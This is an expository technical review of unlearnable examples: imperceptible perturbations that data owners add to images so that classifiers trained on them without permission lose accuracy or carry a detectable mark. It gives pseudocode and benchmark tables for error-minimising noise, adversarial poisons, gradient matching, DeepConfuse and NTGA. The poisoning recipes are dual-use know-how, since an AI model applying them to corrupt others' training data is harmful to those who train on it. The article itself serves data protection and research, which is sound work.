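# Small perturbations in training data as a deterrent to unauthorised learning, and their effect on model accuracy

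## What is added to the data, and what it is meant to do

Owners of photographs, text or recordings can alter their data slightly before publishing it, so that a machine-learning model trained on it without permission either performs badly or carries evidence of the training. The alteration, called a perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, so what follows concerns images unless stated otherwise.

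Suppose a woman posts a portrait of herself on a social network. Before the upload, a program adds a pattern to the pixels that is too weak for her friends to notice. A company later copies the portrait and her account name and uses both to train a facial recognition model. If the protection has worked, the model will not recognise her in later security camera footage, which does not carry the pattern. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) had such selfies in mind in *Unlearnable Examples*, and required that the altered picture still serve as a profile photo. In this example the woman is the protector and the company is the trainer, but a photographer or the social network itself could also be the protector.

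### Training, accuracy and the size of a change

A classifier is a function F with many adjustable values, called parameters and written θ. For each training image x with label y, a loss function L measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. Training changes θ in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a batch of images. A low loss shows only that the model fits its training images, so researchers also measure accuracy, the share of test images held back from training that the model labels correctly. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test images. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%. Larger tests use ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes.

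The released image is x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation. A norm measures the size of δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the norms in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Work on protecting data mostly uses L-infinity and writes the limit as ε, the perturbation budget. This limits how much each pixel can change but allows every pixel to change.

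Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. One brightness level is then 1/255. Under a budget of ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the protector can move each red, green or blue value up or down by at most 8 levels, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the protector shifts all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 levels, the L2 norm of δ is about 1.7. Switching a single value from fully dark to fully bright gives a smaller L2 norm, 1.0, but the L-infinity norm is also 1.0, which is over thirty times the budget.

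The 8/255 limit is a convention, which Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) adopt as standard practice in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that people cannot see changes of that size. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive. A small limit can also exclude changes that leave a picture usable. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) set an average of 22 of each picture's 3,072 values to full brightness, which breaks any small L-infinity limit but leaves the subject recognisable.

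*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how a change of only eight levels can matter to a model, using the simplest case, a linear model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If δ moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about 96 times m. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the cap on each pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The argument concerns a model whose weights are already fixed, and deep networks are not linear, so it gives only an intuition for the protector's case.

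### The protector's problem

The protector wants to choose the perturbations so that training itself goes wrong. Fowl and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

- **Outer problem:** choose δ to maximise the average of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) over clean images x with labels y, subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every released image i.
- **Inner problem:** θ(δ) is the θ that minimises the sum of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the released images.

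In the inner problem, the trainer uses ordinary training to look for the parameters that best fit the released images. Those images contain δ, so the resulting parameters depend on δ. In the outer problem, the protector looks for the δ that makes those parameters perform as badly as possible on clean images. The labels stay correct, so the protector can influence the model only through the pixels.

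For simple models, such as support vector machines (classifiers that draw the widest possible boundary between two classes), the protector can often calculate exactly how the solution of the inner problem changes with the data. This is infeasible for deep networks. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) explains that improving δ by a single step would require the protector to compute gradients back through the whole training procedure. For CIFAR-10, δ has about 154 million entries, and training for 50 passes through the data in batches of 64 images takes some 39,000 parameter updates. The protector would have to trace the influence of δ through all of these updates, adjust δ slightly and begin again. Replacing the full run with a handful of training steps makes the calculation feasible, but the resulting perturbations do little against deep networks.

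Even an exact solution would fit only one architecture and one training recipe, and the protector does not know which the trainer will use, so practical methods approximate the solution. Most compute δ on a surrogate, which is the protector's own substitute for the trainer's model. Others generate δ from a formula instead of a model, for instance as Perlin noise, a type of noise used in computer graphics to create natural-looking textures.

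### Who controls what, and when

Huang and colleagues assume that the protector has full access to the data to be protected but cannot interfere with training, see the rest of the training set or revise the images after release. The trainer chooses the architecture, starting parameters and training procedure, and may compress, resize, blur or otherwise process the images before training. Many experiments make the protector's task easier by perturbing every image the trainer uses. That assumption suits a platform that alters all its users' uploads better than it suits a single user.

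*SoK*, a review of 187 works by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), states the protector's aim as a probability. A model trained on the protected data should score at or below a small threshold τ on clean test data with probability at least 1 − α. The protector wants τ and α to be small for every algorithm a trainer might choose. Experiments cannot establish this because they cover a finite list of models and algorithms, and a low reported accuracy applies only to those tested.

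The trainer also gains an advantage over time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, compare two games. In the static game, the protector releases perturbed data and the trainer trains on it once. In the dynamic game, which they consider the realistic one, play continues in rounds and the trainer keeps all the data collected so far. If the trainer later finds a method that resists the old perturbations, they can train on the old pictures and ignore newer, better-protected ones. The protector cannot change a perturbation after uploading the picture, so the perturbation must also work against methods developed later.

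The argument is strongest for faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30, so the pictures stay useful for a decade or more. Data that lose their value within months would need protection for only that long, because a trainer who waited would lose much of the benefit of using them.

(A warning about vocabulary: Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the person who posts the photo the attacker and the company the defender, following the custom of research on poisoning. Huang and colleagues call the person who posts the photo the defender.)

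### Adversarial examples, backdoors and unlearnable examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters to fool a finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a sample whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with a minimal perturbation. The alteration happens after training and does not change the model. The model's owner commits to a model first and the person altering the input can adapt to it, which is the reverse of the protector's situation.

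In a backdoor attack, the attacker places a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, in some of the training images. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains the trigger, and works normally otherwise. Huang and colleagues reject backdoors as a way to make data unusable because the model still works on inputs without the trigger. The security camera's picture contains no trigger, so the model would recognise the woman as usual.

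With unlearnable examples, only the training data is perturbed. The model later fails on ordinary, unaltered inputs because of what it learned, or did not learn, from the perturbed data. Security researchers class this as an availability attack, a form of data poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy in general rather than only on a few chosen targets.

The categories describe how someone uses an altered image, and one image can belong to two of them. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues computed ordinary adversarial examples against a model trained on clean data, then used them as training images with their original labels. New models trained on them did very badly on clean images. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes machine unlearning, which is different despite the similar name, as removing the influence of particular data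 from a model that has already learned from them, often to comply with privacy law.

### Spoiling the model or marking the data

Perturbations can deter unauthorised training by making it pointless or detectable. The first strategy spoils the model, so it aims to reduce accuracy on clean (unperturbed) data as far as possible. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl and colleagues give the example of a social media company that must show its users' images publicly but wants them to be worthless to competitors as training data. When Huang and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image, the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93%.

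A protector with only a few pictures in a large training set cannot expect such a collapse, so the relevant measure is the model's accuracy on that protector. In a facial recognition test with a budget of 8/255, Fowl and colleagues perturbed only the pictures of the users they wanted to protect. Their adversarial examples lowered accuracy on those users from 86% to 8%.

The second strategy, data marking, leaves the model working. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) perturb images so that a model trained on them carries a statistical trace that the data's owner can test for. They argue that ordinary image watermarks don't work for this purpose because training ignores any pattern that does not help with classification. When they marked 1% of ImageNet's training images, their test detected the use of the data at a significance level of one in 10,000, and the model's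 accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of normal.

In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) also formulate marking as a two-level problem. The inner problem is again the trainer's ordinary training run. In the outer problem, the protector minimises the model's loss on a few secret test inputs with randomly chosen labels, whereas a spoiler would maximise the model's loss on clean images. This problem also requires too much computation to solve directly, so they approximate it with a surrogate.

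Marking should leave clean accuracy unchanged for two reasons. The owner may want authorised users to get full value from the data, which Bouaziz and colleagues state as a requirement, and a trainer who noticed a drop would have reason to look for the mark and remove it. A loss of 0.1 points is therefore a success for a mark but a failure for a spoiler, which is meant to lower accuracy.

Marking data does not stop anyone from training on it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the signal as evidence instead of sabotage. Such evidence deters only a trainer who expects the owner to test for the signal and to have some remedy if the result is positive.

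### How poisoning became a form of protection

Early research on data poisoning took the attacker's point of view and studied simple models such as support vector machines. Around 2019, some researchers noticed that data owners might want to poison their own data. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) observed that an organisation may agree to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research but not want the recipient to build a good model from it. While earlier poisoning methods tried to change as few samples as possible, theirs changed every sample by a bounded amount, and it cut a small network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 77.28% to 28.77%. *TensorClog* (2019) presented poisoning as a way to protect users' privacy.

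Fawkes, a free program that perturbs portraits to hinder facial recognition, followed in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cited several proposals for poisoning face images on social media. Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples" in January 2021, and both papers by Fowl and colleagues appeared within the next five months. Tools for artists, such as Glaze and Nightshade, came later and are aimed at image generators.

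In the second of those papers, Fowl and colleagues compared the early methods under one training set-up, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, every training image perturbed and a budget of 8/255:

| Perturbation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment (Fowl and colleagues, March 2021) | 53.67% |
| Feng and colleagues | 31.10% |
| Unlearnable examples (Huang and colleagues) | 19.85% |
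| Adversarial examples as training data (Fowl and colleagues, June 2021) | 6.25% |

TensorClog did poorly partly because its designers built it for trainers who reuse a known, fixed network, and here the trainer started from scratch. Random noise within the same size limit lowered the trainer's accuracy by only four points, against 88 for the strongest method, so nearly all of the damage comes from how the protector arranges the change across the pixels rather than from its size.

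## Noise computed with a surrogate model

The two best-known methods for computing the noise date from 2021, and both use the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels. For each colour value in an image, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The protector can shift every value slightly against the gradient to lower the loss, or along it to raise the loss. After each shift, a program trims any total change that exceeds ε and computes the gradient again. Researchers call this loop projected gradient descent, or PGD. Noise made in either direction can spoil a model later trained on the images.

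### Lowering the loss

Huang and colleagues chose to lower the loss. Their error-minimising noise comes from this problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner minimum looks for noise that makes the surrogate more confident of the correct label. The outer minimum trains the surrogate on the noisy images. The program alternates between the two:

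```
start with a surrogate θ and perturbations δ
repeat
    for M steps:
        train θ on a batch of (x + δ, y)
    for every image x with label y:
        repeat T times:
            δ ← δ − α · sign(gradient of L(F(x + δ; θ), y) in x)
            clip δ to the range −ε to ε
until the surrogate's error on the images x + δ falls below λ
release x + δ with the correct label y
```

For CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a ResNet-18, M was 10, T was 20 and α was a tenth of ε, or 0.8 brightness levels. Twenty steps of that size can move a value across its whole permitted range. The loop stopped once the surrogate mislabelled fewer than 1% of the noisy images. Huang and colleagues limited how long the surrogate trained between rounds, presumably because a surrogate that had already learned the images would have a low loss even without the noise.

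Both levels of this problem lower the same loss, whereas in the protector's two-level problem one level lowers a loss and the other raises one. The calculation does not include accuracy on clean images, so Huang and colleagues had to train new models to discover that this accuracy collapses.

### Raising the loss

The adversarial examples that Fowl and colleagues used as training data raise the loss instead. The untargeted version moves each image away from its correct label y, as judged by a surrogate with fixed parameters θ*:

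max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ; θ*), y)

The targeted version moves it towards a particular wrong label g(y), which is the same for every image of a class:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ; θ*), g(y))

```
train a surrogate on clean images and freeze its parameters θ*
for every image x with label y:
    repeat 250 times:
        untargeted: push δ along the gradient of the loss for y
        targeted:   push δ against the gradient of the loss for g(y)
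        clip δ to the range −ε to ε
release x + δ with the correct label y
```

The surrogate never trains on the perturbed images, so the protector doesn't have to alternate between training it and updating the noise, and can process each image independently. In the CIFAR-10 test that ended at 6.25% accuracy, the surrogate and the trainer's network were both ResNet-18s.

Huang and colleagues had tried almost the same thing a few months earlier. They also computed error-maximising noise for each image on a pretrained ResNet-18, but found that it did not stop a new network from learning. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the difference to the number of PGD steps, which was 20 for Huang and colleagues and 250 for Fowl and colleagues. That may well be right, but Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are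 More Effective*, found that stronger adversarial attacks, which fool a wider range of trained models, do not spoil training more.

### Why opposite directions can have the same effect

The usual loss for classifiers is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. During training, an image pushes up the model's score for the correct class with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.9 when p is 0.1 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Error-minimising noise is enough on its own to predict the label, so p soon gets close to 1 for an image that contains it. After that, the picture under the noise has almost no influence on the parameters. The model therefore learns little that it can use to classify clean test images, which lack the noise.

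This explanation is incomplete, because the noise lowers the loss of the protector's surrogate, while the trainer's model starts from random parameters and has to learn how the noise relates to the labels. The protection therefore depends on the model learning the noise before it learns the content. The results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fit this account. They trained models for 100 epochs (passes over the data) and recorded the highest clean accuracy each one reached. This peak accuracy was lowest for the perturbed datasets on which training loss fell fastest.

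Huang and colleagues also tested whether models learn the noise. They used one noise pattern per class, trained a ResNet-18, and then added one class's pattern to test images of other classes. When at least 80% of the training images carried error-minimising noise, the model assigned about three-quarters of these test images to the pattern's class.

Error-maximising noise makes a model associate features with the wrong class. Suppose the protector alters a photograph of a cat until the surrogate classifies it as a ship. The released image is still labelled "cat", so the trainer's model learns to associate ship-like details with cats, and may later classify a clean photograph of a ship as a cat. Fowl and colleagues tested this idea by relabelling the altered images with the classes the surrogate had assigned them. The relabelled images became useful for training a classifier of ordinary pictures.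 The perturbations must therefore contain real features of the wrong class that people can't see.

The accuracies are consistent with this. An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than guessing, as expected of a model that has learned systematically wrong associations. A model trained on data with error-minimising noise reached almost 20%, which suggests that it had learned a little of the real content.

Teaching false associations seems to take longer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a leading error-maximising method was seven times less effective if training stopped at epoch 8. A trainer who keeps some clean images for testing could notice that accuracy peaks early and use the model from that point, so accuracy at the end of training can overstate a method's effectiveness.

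### One pattern per class or one per image

Both recipes can produce sample-wise noise, with a separate δ for each image, or class-wise noise, with one δ for all images of a class. Huang and colleagues made class-wise noise by keeping a single pattern for each class and adjusting it slightly for one image after another. They compared the two forms of error-minimising noise on four datasets, using ResNet-18 as both the surrogate and the trainer's network. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those of CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives clean accuracy without and then with the noise.

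| Dataset | ε | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 16/255 | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

(The ImageNet baselines differ because Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the images in the sample-wise test, to save computation.)

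Class-wise noise reduced accuracy more than sample-wise noise on every dataset except SVHN, where both reduced it to chance. The gap was widest with 100 classes. Class-wise noise also remained more effective when the trainer processed the images. Under mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training images, the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 58.51% with sample-wise noise but only to 17.63% with class-wise noise.

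Part of this strength does not come from optimisation. As a control, Huang and colleagues added random noise of the same size. A different random pattern on each image did little harm, but one random pattern per class stopped the network from learning anything useful after about the 15th epoch. Any pattern that always appears with the same label makes that label easy to predict. Optimisation makes the effect start sooner. With random class-wise noise, a trainer could stop at epoch 15 and keep a good model. With class-wise error-maximising noise, clean accuracy still peaked at 50%, while with error-minimising noise, whether per image or per class, it stayed below 23% throughout training.

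Class-wise noise also takes less computation than sample-wise noise. For CIFAR-10, the protector needs ten patterns instead of 50,000. Huang and colleagues could compute the ten patterns from a fifth of the images in about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with about 60% for sample-wise noise. A platform could compute its class-wise patterns once and add them to each new upload, but it would have to compute sample-wise noise separately for every picture.

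But class-wise noise is easier to expose. A trainer who finds the original of one released picture can subtract it from the released version to get the pattern, then remove that pattern from every image in the class. With sample-wise noise, the subtraction cleans only that one picture, which the trainer already has in its original form. Huang and colleagues tried making the pattern less uniform. When they computed two sets of class-wise noise and picked one at random for each image, accuracy rose from 16.42% to 25.41%. A 16-by-16-pixel patch of noise, a quarter of the picture's area, held accuracy to 19.19% even though its position varied from image to image. An 8-by-8 patch left accuracy at 87.23%.

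Huang and colleagues thought the two forms work differently, since sample-wise noise has no explicit connection with the label. The difference may be smaller than they thought, because simple linear models can recognise the perturbations that many later methods produce, as Liu and colleagues note.

### Attempts at the two-level problem itself

Unlike these two recipes, three other methods account for how the trainer's model will perform on clean images. Each replaces the trainer's full training run with something easier to calculate.

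The first is gradient matching, which Fowl and colleagues proposed in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*. It uses two gradients, this time with respect to the surrogate's parameters instead of the pixels. One, g_train, is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the perturbed images, which the trainer will follow. The other, g_bad, is the gradient of a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), on the clean images. The reversed loss is low when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The protector adjusts δ to minimise

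A = 1 − (g_train · g_bad) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_bad‖)

A is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. In that case, each step the trainer takes to fit the perturbed images also makes the model worse on clean ones. The weak point is that the protector aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, those of a surrogate fully trained on clean data. The trainer's model passes through thousands of other parameter settings, where the gradients may not align.

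Fowl and colleagues computed their noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate, using 240 optimisation steps and eight random starting points. At ε = 8/255, the noise lowered a new ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.16% to 36.83% on CIFAR-10, and from 65.70% to 37.58% on the full ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result depended heavily on the training recipe. Accuracy fell only to 55.34% when they trained the same architecture with a widely used public program instead of their own.

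The method suits a platform that receives its data gradually. With the public program, perturbations based on 10% of CIFAR-10 limited accuracy to 44.09%, slightly below the 46.66% from using the whole dataset. Optimising each image separately, as a platform would do with individual uploads, lowered accuracy to 36.42%. With only 5% of the data, the protection was weaker, and accuracy reached 59.59% with separate optimisation and 74.64% with joint optimisation.

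DeepConfuse, a 2019 method by Feng and colleagues, trains a generator to turn an image x into a perturbation g(x). The generator is an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again. A surrogate classifier, which stands in for the trainer's model, learns from the perturbed images x + g(x) in the ordinary way. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters to raise this classifier's loss on clean images. Once trained, the generator can perturb a new image in a single pass.

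DeepConfuse is hard to train because each of its two networks keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) reports that DeepConfuse has trouble converging and takes five to seven days to produce a perturbed CIFAR-10. In the paper's own run with ε = 8/255, DeepConfuse lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 91.92% to 41.10%.

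Yuan and Wu's own method, NTGA, avoids simulating training at all. It relies on a mathematical result about extremely wide networks. As the width of a network grows towards infinity, its average prediction after any amount of training approaches a formula that contains no individual parameters. The formula depends on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two images are from the network's point of view. If K_DD holds the similarities among the training images, K_VD the similarities between held-out images and training images, and Y the training labels, then the predictions for the held-out images after training time t are

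f_t = K_VD · K_DD⁻¹ · (I − e^(−η·K_DD·t)) · Y

where η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. At t = 0 the bracket is zero and the network predicts nothing. As t grows, the bracket approaches I and the network fits its training labels completely. The perturbations affect the predictions only through the two similarity matrices, so the protector can differentiate the held-out loss with respect to δ directly, without going back through thousands of updates. Yuan and Wu held out 15% of the training images for this purpose and adjusted δ in ten steps of gradient ascent.

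The protector has to choose t, and a small value works best. In the CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet-18, t = 8 gave a clean accuracy of 33.29%, while an infinite t gave 81.45%. Noise that takes effect only after infinitely long training is of little use, because real trainers stop long before that.

With 42,500 training images, K_DD has 1.8 billion entries, so Yuan and Wu split the images into blocks of 4,000 and solved each block separately, which took about five hours in total. The perturbations were much more effective when many images were optimised together. With a simpler surrogate, a ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 89.78% when the protector optimised each image alone, 80.34% with blocks of 100 images, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. Gradient matching did not need this joint optimisation, perhaps because it gives every image the same target direction in advance.

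NTGA was much weaker on larger images. On two ImageNet classes, bulbuls and jellyfish, with a large ε of 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels), it reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 99.80% to 76.40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From the surrogate to other networks

These methods are useful only if the noise also works on networks unlike the surrogate. The table gives clean accuracy without and with protection for two networks tested in several of the original studies. DenseNet-121 is much deeper than ResNet-18 and has a different pattern of connections. All results are for CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed and ε = 8/255.

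| Method | Surrogate | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise (Huang and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 95.04% → 20.25% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise (Huang and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 94.95% → 16.42% | 95.12% → 14.71% |
| Gradient matching (Fowl and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 93.16% → 55.34% | 93.80% → 49.23% |
| DeepConfuse (run by Yuan and Wu) | Small convolutional network | 91.92% → 41.10% | 92.71% → 54.99% |
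| NTGA (Yuan and Wu) | Infinitely wide convolutional network | 91.92% → 33.29% | 92.71% → 37.79% |

Error-minimising noise was almost as effective on DenseNet-121 as on ResNet-18, and gradient matching worked better on DenseNet-121. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the noise lost the most effectiveness on VGG-11, an older and simpler design, which reached 29.00% accuracy when trained on data with sample-wise noise.

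Yuan and Wu designed NTGA to produce noise that transfers to other networks. Its formula describes the average of infinitely many wide networks, so the noise cannot depend on the peculiarities of a single one. They also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the training data and found that it was lower in wider networks. Noise that works on a smoother loss surface is more likely to work on another network with a slightly different surface. Still, their results on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were no better than those Huang and colleagues obtained with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and Liu and colleagues have since used a purely linear surrogate to compute noise that works on deep networks.

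A more powerful surrogate can make the noise more effective. Fowl and colleagues tested gradient matching on a face-recognition task. With unperturbed training data, a ResNet-18 identified 91.02% of faces correctly. Adding noise computed with a ResNet-18 surrogate reduced this to 85.54%, and noise computed with the larger ResNet-50 reduced it to 79.53%.

The surrogate does not have to be trained on the data that the noise will protect. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise noise on ImageNet and added it to CIFAR-10, after matching each CIFAR-10 class by eye to a similar ImageNet class, such as Siamese cats for cats, zebras for horses and oxen for deer. Clean accuracy fell to around 10% on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Someone with few pictures to protect could therefore compute the noise on a public dataset.

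### The face-recognition case study

Huang and colleagues tested noise computed with a surrogate model in a situation like that of the woman with her portrait. They took WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people, and added noise to the photographs of 50 of them. They computed the noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate and photographs of 100 other people from a separate collection, CelebA. They then trained a model with a different architecture, Inception-ResNet, on all of WebFace, leaving the other 10,525 people's photographs unaltered. On clean test photographs, the model recognised the protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

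The model in this test had to choose a name from a fixed list. Many face-recognition systems instead convert each photograph into a set of numerical features and compare two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The protection largely failed against a model of this type. It was somewhat less reliable on the 50 protected people than on the others, but still good, because it had learned how to compare faces from the other people's photographs. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which photographs of 2,622 people, about a quarter as many as in WebFace, were enough to train a high-quality system of this type.

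The comparison broke down only when the researchers perturbed all of WebFace. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system rates a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching pair, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The woman's own noise can therefore protect her if the company trains a classifier that has her as one of its categories, but if the company's system compares photographs, she depends on nearly everyone else in the training data having protected their photographs too.

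### New measurements from 2026

The original studies' figures are hard to compare because their training recipes differed. Two studies from 2026 reran some of the methods on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 100 epochs with random flips and crops. Error-minimising noise lowered its clean accuracy from 91.45% to 24.82%, which is about five points higher than the accuracy originally reported with the noise.

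In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) compared four of the methods on one network, a pretrained ResNet-50. They trained it for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, without flips, crops or other data augmentation.

| Method | Original clean accuracy with protection | Pretrained ResNet-50, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 19.93% (ResNet-18) | 30.76% |
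| DeepConfuse | 28.77% (small network) | 40.21% |
| NTGA | 33.29% (ResNet-18) | 55.32% |
| Error-maximising noise | 6.25% (ResNet-18) | 76.56% |

Every method did worse than in its original study, and error-maximising noise went from the strongest to the weakest. The comparison does not report the same network's accuracy on unprotected data, so it is better for ranking the methods than for estimating how much accuracy each one removes. The ranking may also not hold elsewhere. Hapuarachchi and Xiong warn that such results depend heavily on the dataset and architecture, and they point out that two earlier studies disagreed about whether error-maximising noise or NTGA protects better.

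The reversal is plausibly due to the pretrained network. Error-maximising noise works only if the trainer's model learns false associations, and a network that can already recognise cats and ships, and changes only slowly, may never learn them. Error-minimising noise kept more of its effect in this test and also held up when Liu and colleagues trained a model from scratch, so on current evidence it is the more dependable of the two main methods.

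## Why models learn the noise instead of the content

Error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise, NTGA and DeepConfuse are calculated in different ways, but all four leave a network with low clean accuracy. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for what these perturbations have in common. They separated the perturbations from the pictures, gave each one its picture's label and trained a linear classifier to sort them. This kind of classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest total. It correctly sorted every perturbation from DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise and targeted error-maximising noise, and 91.5% of those from untargeted error-maximising noise. When trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of classifier correctly sorted only 49.9% of them.

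Yu and colleagues concluded that the perturbations act as shortcuts, features that predict the label during training but have nothing to do with the content. Shortcuts also arise by accident. For example, a network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow without the grass. Protective noise is a deliberate shortcut, and the network learns it instead of the cow's shape because the noise is much easier to learn.

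Yu and colleagues also tested whether linear separability itself makes the noise effective or is just a by-product of how protectors compute it. They generated separable noise by formula, without a surrogate, and a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting data reached only 13.54% accuracy on clean data. They also replaced the surrogates' activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, because the usual ones make a network piecewise linear. The noise computed with these surrogates was still almost perfectly separable.

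### A worked example

Changing each pixel value by eight brightness levels can affect a detector's result more than the picture itself does, as an example with two classes shows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the protector draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each one. With ε set to eight brightness levels, the protector adds ε times this sign pattern to every image of class A and subtracts it from every image of class B. A linear detector multiplies each pixel value by its sign and adds up the results. A positive total means class A, and a negative total class B.

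The pattern's contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to ε × 3,072, or about 96 at ε = 8/255. The picture's contributions mostly cancel. If the pixel values are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, their total is typically about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, in either direction. The pattern's total is therefore about seven times as large as the picture's, although the pattern changes each pixel by only 8 brightness levels and the picture's standard deviation is about 64. At this strength, the detector makes almost no mistakes. At 2/255, the pattern contributes 24 and the detector mislabels about 4% of images. At 1/255, it contributes 12, slightly less than the picture's typical total, and the error rate is about 19%.

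Larger pictures help the protector, because the pattern's total grows in proportion to the number of values in the picture, while the background's total grows only with the square root of that number. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a pattern that changes each value by one brightness level would contribute 590, against a background of about 97.

The calculation assumes that the two classes are equally common, the signs are independent of the pictures, the background total follows a normal distribution and no pixel value hits the limits of black or white. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the background would be larger for some sign patterns than for others. In the calculation, the detector is also supplied with the pattern in advance, whereas a trainer's model has to learn it.

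Real images behave much like this. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, added a different random sign pattern to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at 8/255 and used the patterns themselves as the weights of a linear classifier. It labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. They also proved that N images with d values each, in C classes with such patterns, are linearly separable with a probability of at least

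1 − NC · (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the theorem becomes informative only when each image has more than about 250,000 values, or roughly 290 by 290 pixels. The experiment is better evidence for small images.

Deep networks find such patterns by themselves. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one random sign pattern per class, at 8/255, had 10.03% accuracy on clean images, about the same as guessing.

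If the trainer mirrors a picture or shifts it by a pixel, the signs in the example no longer line up with the detector's weights, and the pattern contributes about 2 instead of 96. Yu and colleagues had this problem when they drew their synthetic noise separately for each pixel, and networks trained with random crops and flips remained highly accurate on clean images. They solved this by repeating each value over a small square patch. The per-pixel noise also varied among the images of a class, which may be why it failed where a single random pattern per class has worked in other studies.

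### Signs that trained networks rely on the noise

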